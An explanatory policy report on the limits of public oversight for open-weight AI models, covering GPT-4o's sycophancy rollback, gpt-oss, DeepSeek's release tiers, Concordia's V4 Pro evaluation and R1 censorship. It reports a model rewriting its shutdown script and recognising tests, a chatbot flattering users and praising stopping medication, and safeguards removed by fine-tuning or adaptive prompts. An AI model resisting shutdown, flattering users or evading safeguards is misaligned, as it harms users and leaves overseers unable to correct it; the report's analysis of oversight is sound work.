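# Limits of public oversight for open-weight and fine-tuned AI models

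## What continuing oversight requires and what releasing weights removes

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it answers. Most people use AI through a website or app connected to a hosted model, where a company keeps the weights on its own servers and can watch, change or withdraw the service at any time. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machine, retrain it and pass it on without anyone else knowing.

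Regulators have an obvious interest in open-weight models, the best of which are less than a year behind the leading closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). It is much less clear what a public body could do about such a model after its release.

### Weights, derivatives and the word "open"

OpenAI published two open-weight models on 5 August 2025. Training the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The resulting model consists of about 117 billion numbers, in files that would fit on a cheap portable drive.

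Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it can do or how it behaves. For example, someone might fine-tune a model on text in a language that its original training data covered poorly. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, expected this gap to widen when it reviewed open-weight models under a 2023 executive order. People also merge several models into one, prune some of the weights, or make compressed copies, which store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on smaller machines. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss before release, storing most of the weights at about 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. As a result, the larger of the two gpt-oss models fits on a single data-centre processor, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b,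 runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as a decent laptop. A model produced by any of these changes is a derivative, and the released model it started from is its base model.

An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. The Open Source Initiative, which sets a widely used definition of open-source software, counts an AI system as open-source only if its makers also release the complete training code and describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. gpt-oss does not meet this standard. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry lists the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows almost any use, but lists no training data or training code. An outsider can test how gpt-oss-120b answers, but is unlikely to be able to trace an odd answer to the data or training step that caused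 it.

### Four powers, and a chatbot that flattered

Continuing oversight is a standing power to see how a model behaves in use, judge that behaviour by a public standard, require a change, and check that the change took effect. A test before release examines the model only once. An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 illustrates all four parts of continuing oversight on a hosted model, although the company carried out most of them and no public body carried out any.

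On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, conceded that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. None of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. In a small trial, users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

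Users noticed within days. They shared screenshots (CNN, 2025), and one described on Reddit how ChatGPT had praised a decision to stop taking medication (Gerken, BBC, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (CTV News). Late that night, as a stopgap, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April, The Decoder (2025) reported Altman saying that free users already had the old version and paying users would have it later that day.

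OpenAI could see the behaviour because every conversation ran through its servers, while the public saw only what users chose to post. The behaviour could be judged against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models ought to behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy, so Fortune (2025) could report that it went against the company's own goals. The Spec is a public standard only in the sense that the public can read it. Changing the model took one decision by one company, and the change applied to a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. Outsiders could also check the result. A CNN reporter asked the restored ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports any human being a literal deity. One question is not an audit, but anyone with an account could have tested the same service at greater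 length.

OpenAI's account of the decision mentions no regulator. Later, in December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies about chatbot outputs that PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) summarised as sycophantic and delusional. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). A letter is much weaker than an order, but asking for recall procedures makes sense when the company runs the chatbot and can withdraw it.

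### The same powers over a published model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b a little over three months after the rollback. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set the two cases side by side: OpenAI could revert GPT-4o and could not revert gpt-oss-120b, which by the time they wrote had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site where people publish and download models. (Downloads are a poor measure of users. One organisation may fetch the same files many times, and the count misses copies that people pass on elsewhere.)

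If gpt-oss-120b had been released with the same tendency to flatter users, nobody would have had a central view of the problem. People run the model on their own computers or on rented ones, and NTIA lists the loss of visibility into users' actions among the direct consequences of publishing weights. Users could still post screenshots, but a screenshot from a company's app may not show which model produced the answer, whether someone had retrained it, or what instructions the app had added.

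Releasing a model's weights weakens the power to judge it less than the other powers oversight requires, and in one respect strengthens it, because anyone can download the files and test them without asking permission. Casper and colleagues credit the publication of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But such tests establish only the default behaviour of the version tested, and further training can change or remove trained-in behaviour with little effort. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid protections designed to withstand such training, and people have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained out. A regulator therefore learns rather little about a derivative of gpt-oss-120b from a favourable verdict on the original.

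The contrast with GPT-4o is starkest when a change is required. OpenAI says in the model card for *gpt-oss-120b* that it can neither add protections nor revoke access once the weights are out, so before release it tried to estimate what an attacker could make of the model. OpenAI could still publish a corrected version. About two months after release, the model's download page listed 17 recorded changes, including edits to the description and the licence file, but none of these reaches a copy that someone has already saved. To get a correction, the owner of that copy has to learn of it, want it and download it, which someone who likes the old behaviour will not do.

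OpenAI also could not withdraw its model by deleting the original. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* is a copy on the software company's own Hugging Face page, and it would remain there if OpenAI removed the original. Copies can also circulate without a central host. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no single server to remove it from.

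Filters help less with open-weight models than with hosted ones. Companies commonly surround a hosted model with separate programs that screen questions and answers for signs of harm. Casper and colleagues think it is worth publishing such filters along with the weights, but anyone who holds the model can switch them off. OpenAI acknowledged this gap by calling its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card", the name it uses for big hosted launches, because other people would build the systems around gpt-oss and make their own decisions about safety.

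An inspector could still check that OpenAI's page offers the corrected files, or that a particular cloud company has installed them. But there is no list of copies, so nobody could say what share still had the fault.

Researchers are working on parts of this. Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in five areas, covering choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing what tampering can achieve, releasing a model in stages, and tracing models after release. They exclude safeguards that a user can trivially disable, such as ordinary filters. The evidence on training data bears most directly on a case like GPT-4o's. Removing whole fields of hazardous science from the data seems to give lasting protection in some experiments, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering data to influence simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal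 of harmful requests, has not proved durable. Flattery looks much more like a tendency than a body of knowledge, so there is little reason to expect filtering to be more durable against it. Staged release lets a developer watch how a limited group uses a model before everyone has it, and tracing sometimes lets investigators work out where a model came from. None of the five areas offers a way to alter a copy that someone else has already downloaded.

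Users get hosted models to misbehave too, through cleverly worded prompts and through fine-tuning services that the companies sell. Open weights also have advantages for some users, such as a hospital or bank that doesn't want an outside company to see its data. NTIA concluded that governments should weigh marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already pose. It also saw a timing problem in its own approach. Most research uses models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release.

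### From developer to user

Several other parties may stand between OpenAI and a person typing into an app, and each of them sees something different.

OpenAI knows what data it used and how the model did in its tests. After release, it can track download counts and public discussion, but it does not see conversations with the model on other people's machines.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names the telecoms company Orange, the data company Snowflake and AI Sweden as early partners, whose work ranged from hosting the models on their own premises to fine-tuning them on specialised data. A fine-tuner knows its own data and can compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Neither OpenAI nor the fine-tuner has access to the other's data, and OpenAI has no access to the fine-tuned model unless someone shares it.

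Then someone compresses the model or converts it to another format. *gpt-oss-120b*, uploaded to Hugging Face by the user 66ton99, is a version repacked for Apple computers, with 479 downloads in a month. The page lists OpenAI's release as the base model, and a separate note explains that the files came through LM Studio, a program for running models at home, and that the uploader did not retrain them. Nobody had to provide labelling this detailed, but a visitor must still trust it or compare the weights. The uploader learns how many people downloaded the files but not what they did with them.

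There are two kinds of host. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face distributes files. It can see who uploads what and how often people download it, and it can take a file down, but it cannot see what happens on the downloader's machine. A cloud company that runs the model for customers handles every question and answer, so it is technically able to monitor use or replace one version with another. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were on OpenAI's list of launch partners.

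The application maker writes the standing instructions, decides on filters and puts its own brand on the product. It may keep records of conversations. It knows the model's history only from the host or the model's page. The user sees the answers and the brand name.

A regulator who starts from one harmful answer would have to work back up this chain, quite possibly across several countries. Casper and colleagues observe that long supply chains make it easier for a single party to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is accountable. The chain can also be very short. When someone downloads gpt-oss-20b and runs it at home, there is no cloud host or application maker to answer a regulator's questions. NTIA expected large or heavily used models to depend more on commercial data centres, which can receive legal demands such as takedown requests. Small models can run without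 a data centre, and Microsoft was adapting gpt-oss-20b for Windows computers on the day it came out.

Some proposals for public oversight would have a public body review the base model's default behaviour, on the reasoning that many derivatives inherit it. Others rely on licence conditions, which a developer sets for everyone who uses or modifies its model. Still others would have platforms review what their users upload, including Hugging Face and Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models.

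## DeepSeek's 2026 release policy and review before weights are published

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still test the model, retrain it or decide not to release it. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind R1, published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether to release a model. The policy is reportedly the first Chinese policy on severe AI risks written specifically for open weights (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Under this internal policy, DeepSeek itself assigns each model a risk tier and approves its release.

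### Four risk areas and three tiers

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the behaviours DeepSeek includes in this category. In each area, the tests must show what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level.

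DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service, through its website and an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send questions to the model), and also as downloadable weights. The filters on DeepSeek's servers cover the hosted service but don't come with the download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will therefore approve hosting and weights separately, and that before publishing a model's weights it will test the model again with the server-side filters off.

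DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can already download and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. Based on this comparison, it places the model in one of three tiers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the tiers, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives a shorter one in English.

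| Tier | Where the model stands in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that keep working after release; tests without server-side filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
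| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. In its red-line analysis, DeepSeek uses expert judgement rather than a fixed numerical threshold to assess how close the remaining risk comes to that outcome.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. The members come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when it sees a need.

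### One model, three outcomes

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model, M. In three areas (chemistry and biology, manipulation, and loss of control), M is weaker than the best model already available for download. In cyberattacks, it is stronger than any downloadable model but weaker than the best closed ones. DeepSeek assigns a tier in each area and ignores overall benchmark rankings, so M is L2 in cyberattacks and L1 in the other three areas.

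The cyber result alone means the ethics committee has to review the release of M's weights. DeepSeek could meanwhile approve M for its website, where it can filter requests and suspend accounts. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek has to complete the red-line analysis and the tests without filters, and consider whether to give M to a limited group first. If the committee agrees, DeepSeek publishes M with a model card that confirms M went through the assessment, names the risk areas, and summarises the results and the reasons for releasing it.

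Now suppose another month of training makes M as capable as the best closed models at cyberattacks. M becomes L3, and DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can document a safety margin. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, its options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

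Alternatively, suppose DeepSeek leaves M as it was and a rival publishes a model that is better at cyberattacks. M drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or a committee vote, even though its abilities haven't changed.

### How rivals can raise the bar

L1 is based on marginal risk, which NTIA recommended to the American government. If an attacker can already download something stronger, M adds little risk. This argument works well for a single release but has several weaknesses as a standing rule.

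The bar can only rise, because nobody can withdraw the model that sets it, and that model's developer may have no safety policy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that small additions to risk can also accumulate over many releases, even when each looks acceptable on its own. DeepSeek seems to have considered this, since Cheng reports that its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. But the red-line analysis, where the cumulative figure would matter most, begins only at L2.

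A ranking by capability also doesn't account for the hardware a model needs. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that tied for first place among open-weight models on one widely used index in August 2026, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A somewhat weaker model that ran on an ordinary laptop would reach many more people, and it would still be L1.

The two reference sets can overlap. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI (Zhipu), reported a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software. Cornelißen compares this with 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models. On that test alone, a new model scoring 84 would be weaker than the open-weight GLM-5.3 but stronger than both closed models, so it would be both L1 and L3. In practice DeepSeek would use more than one test, and GLM-5.3 was well behind both closed models at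 exploiting the flaws it found. Still, the L2 tier exists only while closed models lead, and it shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

The committee's membership is another weakness. DeepSeek promises to keep its evaluators independent of the teams that manage releases, which is worth having, but everyone with a guaranteed seat on the committee works for DeepSeek, which wants to publish the model.

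Most questions about a model's values never reach the committee. A model as sycophantic as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could be rated L1 in all four areas, unless its flattery amounted to harmful manipulation. So could a model that gave one-sided answers about an election or steered every user towards the same view of a moral dispute. (China's rules on political content are a separate matter.) DeepSeek can reasonably reply that it wrote the policy for catastrophes, but the policy offers almost nothing to a public body that wants a say in how a widely used model treats its users.

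### What Concordia found in V4 Pro

On 25 November, the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation of DeepSeek's current flagship model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek gave up any right to review, change or block the findings, as *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) also reports.

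Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without additional safeguards. It compared the results with those of the April version and three rivals: GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models in every area. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology benchmarks. The August version was much safer than the April version.

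The result that made headlines came from the shutdown tests, where V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without the additional safeguards and in 12% with them. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the safeguards, so the 40% figure is more relevant to open-weight use.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often this would happen in real use, because Concordia often saw signs that V4 Pro recognised the standard shutdown benchmarks as tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the script as an obstacle in a puzzle, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The behaviour is probably not just a result of one test's design. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model able to disable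 software meant to shut it down.

The results on deliberate attacks are less striking but arguably more important. When testers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. The additional safeguards restored 18.2 to 47.3 points. Stan notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle too.

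Under DeepSeek's new policy, this model would probably count as L1. According to Yicai Global, the tiers measure capability, and this model's capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models in every area. DeepSeek could therefore release the weights without an ethics committee vote, even though the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases. The ordinary assessment would still be required, and it might catch the problem because it covers tendencies as well as abilities. Concordia AI warns that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk in deployment.

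The evaluation also came too late to affect the release. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) dates DeepSeek's publication of the weights to 13 August, 104 days before Concordia published its findings. Outside testing before release is possible, since Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before launch in November.

### Testing what an attacker could make

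Someone who downloads the model can do more than turn off the server-side filters. They can also fine-tune it to remove the refusals that its developer trained into it. A test without filters therefore measures the risk from careless users much better than the risk from determined ones.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a determined user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed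 to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test for an open-weight model than one that only switches off filters, because it covers the derivatives as well as the original. But it covered only two areas, and it measured what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in mid-2025. The gpt-oss files remain available, so anyone can try again as training methods improve. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method, but they had no power to make it follow their recommendations. According to its model card, they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11.

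### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework, written for Concordia AI and Z.AI, that sorts models into zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model in full if the risk remains broadly acceptable for both the model and likely modifications of it, including versions with refusals removed. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or by offering the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

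The framework requires even a green-zone model to be safe after modification, which is stricter than testing it without filters. It also has no equivalent of L1's moving bar. Its red lines are outcomes, such as enabling a serious biological threat. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can intervene after release. They compare a release with existing models mainly to decide how much testing it needs. DeepSeek draws on similar red lines but applies them only from L2 upwards.

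The framework, however, leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than offering the model as a closed service. In Concordia's V4 Pro results, published the same month, the model rewrote its shutdown script more than three times as often without the safeguards that a host can provide. This is some evidence of a greater risk, though not proof, since it comes from a laboratory test in which the model may have known it was being watched. DeepSeek's policy is better on this point.

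Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model's ability to find software flaws had grown faster than the company expected. Vetted security partners tested it first in controlled settings, before Z.AI widened access and offered an API. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firm Qi An Xin among the testers, who used the model to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

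*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia who said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of its weights. It also lists the protections Z.AI had added: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, which is the only one of these that comes with the weights.

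The delay gave defenders a head start, which has some value even if two weeks is a short time to fix a thousand serious bugs. It also gave Z.AI a last chance to change its mind. But Z.AI chose the testers, the length of the delay and when to end it, and then helped write the framework that presents the release as good practice.

### Removing knowledge before release

A review before release helps a developer most if the developer can build lasting safeguards into the model. The strongest evidence that this is possible comes from the training-data experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

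The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text about dangerous biology from some of the models' training data. They used a list of terms to flag suspect documents and a second program to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models resisted this far better than models with protections added after training, by more than a factor of ten on the researchers' measure, and showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

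Undoing ordinary safety training is much easier than teaching a model expertise it never acquired. To remove refusals, an attacker only has to change how the model responds with knowledge it already has, whereas adding new expertise requires finding the material and training the model on it.

Even so, filtering does not remove the risk. O'Brien and colleagues found in the same experiments that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. The models were small by current standards, at about a seventeenth of the size of gpt-oss-120b. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers also do not yet know well which texts produce which abilities. Cyber skills look particularly hard to filter out, because finding a flaw in a program draws on much the same knowledge as writing or repairing one. A developer could hardly remove that knowledge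 from a model that it sells to programmers.

Values are harder still, because a developer that wanted a less flattering model would have no body of knowledge to delete. The model needs examples of praise to write a birthday message, and it needs the case for a bad decision to argue against it. A flattering model and a frank one could have been trained on exactly the same books. Political slant is similar, since a fair account of a dispute needs most of the facts that a biased account would use.

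This affects what a public review could achieve. If a reviewer persuades a developer to remove knowledge of dangerous biology, much of the benefit may survive in derivatives. But persuading the developer to make the model less flattering helps only as long as people don't change its behaviour. Many people won't, so this would still be worth something, but it would give the public no control over anyone who wants a different model.

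Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company had filtered its data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. The new policy commits the company to filtering its data and describing it with each release. A description may help, but a reviewer would have to search the data or attack the model to confirm that a subject was missing.

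### What a public body would need

To take part in the decision about M, a public body would need to hear about M before the weights were out and have enough time to review it. GLM-5.3's two extra weeks might be enough to repeat the developer's own tests, but probably not to design new ones and have the developer retrain the model in response.

A public body reviewing a model before release would need the weights. Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, so it could not learn how the model would behave after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues argue that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and to the model's internal workings. The public body would also need the computers and staff to do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or the money to pay someone independent to do it.

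An outside review would also need DeepSeek's reasoning. The company promises to publish a summary of its results and its reasons for release, but *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Without that analysis, an outsider could not tell whether the margin was comfortable or very thin.

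Choosing which standard to apply is harder. If a public body adopted DeepSeek's tiers, its threshold would move whenever a company published a stronger model. With a fixed threshold, the body might block a model weaker than one already on every hosting platform, which would harm the developer greatly and protect almost nobody. One possible compromise is to use fixed thresholds to decide which models get a full review, and to treat marginal risk as one consideration within that review. The body could add tests for flattery or political even-handedness if its public cared about them.

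The public body would also need the power to block a release, or at least delay it. Some proposed American laws would give a government agency this power. Without it, the public body could only advise, like the experts who reviewed OpenAI's tests, whose advice the company was free to decline.

Once DeepSeek publishes the weights, most of this power is gone. The company says it will follow public reports and research about its released models and take complaints through a published contact address. It also says its licence and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy, although it mainly uses the MIT licence, which forbids no particular use. Tse and colleagues suggest watching derivatives on public platforms and sharing early warnings of misuse. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its release, they recommend that the wider ecosystem respond.

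A public body could join in all of that. It could test the published files, warn people about them and help likely targets prepare, for instance by getting software makers to fix flaws or DNA suppliers to screen orders. It could also apply what it learned to the review of the developer's next model. But anyone who saved V4 Pro's April weights can go on using them, even after a safer successor is released.

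## DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776: how a fine-tuner changed a model's political answers

DeepSeek's release policy is about catastrophes, while an older and stricter set of Chinese rules governs what chatbots tell the public about politics. Those rules also affect users outside China. If a company in Ohio runs R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, on its own servers with no connection to DeepSeek, the model will still usually give the official Chinese position on Taiwan. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 fine-tuned to answer such questions freely. The Chinese state's supervision of default behaviour had affected the model's weights, but Perplexity undid much of that effect within weeks of R1's release.

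### What China requires of a chatbot

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also covers discrimination, obscenity and false information, which many other governments worry about too.

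The Measures give the Chinese state all four powers of continuing oversight of a hosted chatbot. Users can complain to the authorities, and providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data on request. Article 4 sets the standard, which anyone can read. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to make corrections, and they can inspect the corrected version because it still runs on the provider's machines.

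Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator counted 439 registered services at the end of June 2025 (MLex, 2025). Local offices had recorded another 233 applications that used an already registered model, for example through an API. This arrangement assumes that an application will mostly behave like the model it uses.

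The way China tests models helps explain why political answers end up in the weights. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any other program processes it, so a company could fail with an unrestrained model even if it had an excellent keyword filter. The standard also discourages blanket refusals. A model should decline only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content. The easiest way to meet both requirements on a question about Taiwan is to train the model to give an approved answer.

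The standard came too late to explain R1, but it grew out of a technical document of February 2024. That document already covered test questions for a model's output and a separate set for its refusals, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Such standards are formally voluntary, as chinapolicy notes in *Institutionalising open source*, but this one supports registration, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. DeepSeek was among the organisations that drafted the standard.

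The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Neither the Measures nor these testing requirements are aimed at publishing weights. On a plain reading, a laboratory that uploaded a model and ran no Chinese service would have nothing to register. DeepSeek does run a Chinese service, so the rules applied to its chatbot. It could perhaps have trained a second R1 for foreigners, but that would have meant extra work, and people in China could have downloaded it.

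A Chinese company that puts a downloaded model into a public app becomes a provider itself. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a Chinese infringement case in which the court's reasoning suggested that modifying an open model and using it commercially each increase a company's responsibility. For services based abroad, Article 20 provides for "technical measures", which in practice means blocking them in China, so Chinese regulators cannot use it to correct a copy of R1 running in another country.

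Rules for the weights themselves may follow. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* (2026) described signs of such rules. It also noted that open weights are useful to the Chinese state because government and military users can run them offline on classified data.

### What the downloaded model does

Early reports disagreed about whether the downloaded model was censored. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) stated that the censorship seemed to be absent when people ran the model locally. This was wrong about R1 itself, probably because people were running smaller models instead. R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a home computer, so people at home usually ran one of six "distilled" models. DeepSeek had made these by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen, model families from Meta and Alibaba, on about 800,000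 samples produced with R1.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and the distilled models separately. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded any question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count as political censorship. They then kept only the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored.

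For that collection, the researchers chose only questions that R1 censors, so they generated 30 new questions for each category to compare topics fairly. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories. It censored two thirds even in the category with the lowest rate, the Great Leap Forward.

Only 2.7% of the censored answers in the main collection were outright refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China. When asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step in these cases. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored almost all of its answers in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. It showed no sign of censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate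 articles on the same subjects. The training seems to have taught R1 to censor its answers to direct questions without removing the underlying knowledge.

The same 10,030 questions produced very different results in related models:

| Model | Result on the questions that R1 censors |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% censored |
| Six distilled models | 0.15% to 0.30% censored |
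| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | 13 clear refusals |
| R1 1776 | No refusals or stock answers |

The company hosting a model can also add its own censorship. The downloaded version of QwQ-32B answered almost everything, while Alibaba's web chatbot, running the same model, was much stricter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a similar mixture, with a substantial part in the weights and more in filters around the hosted service.

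Counting refusals and stock phrases probably understates the problem, because a model can answer every question and still leave out what the Chinese government would rather not discuss. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers and found that material on governance, civic rights and public mobilisation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, found techniques of official persuasion in R1 on DeepSeek's app, in R1 on Hugging Face's servers, and in smaller versions labelled "uncensored" that it ran on its own computers.

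The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes R1-0528, the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025, as the company's most strictly controlled model to that date. DeepSeek could move its app's users to the stricter version, but not anyone who had saved the January weights.

### The American government's test

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and a later model, V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the evaluation, which compared these models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, most of them measuring ability, cost and security. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives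 as the American models.

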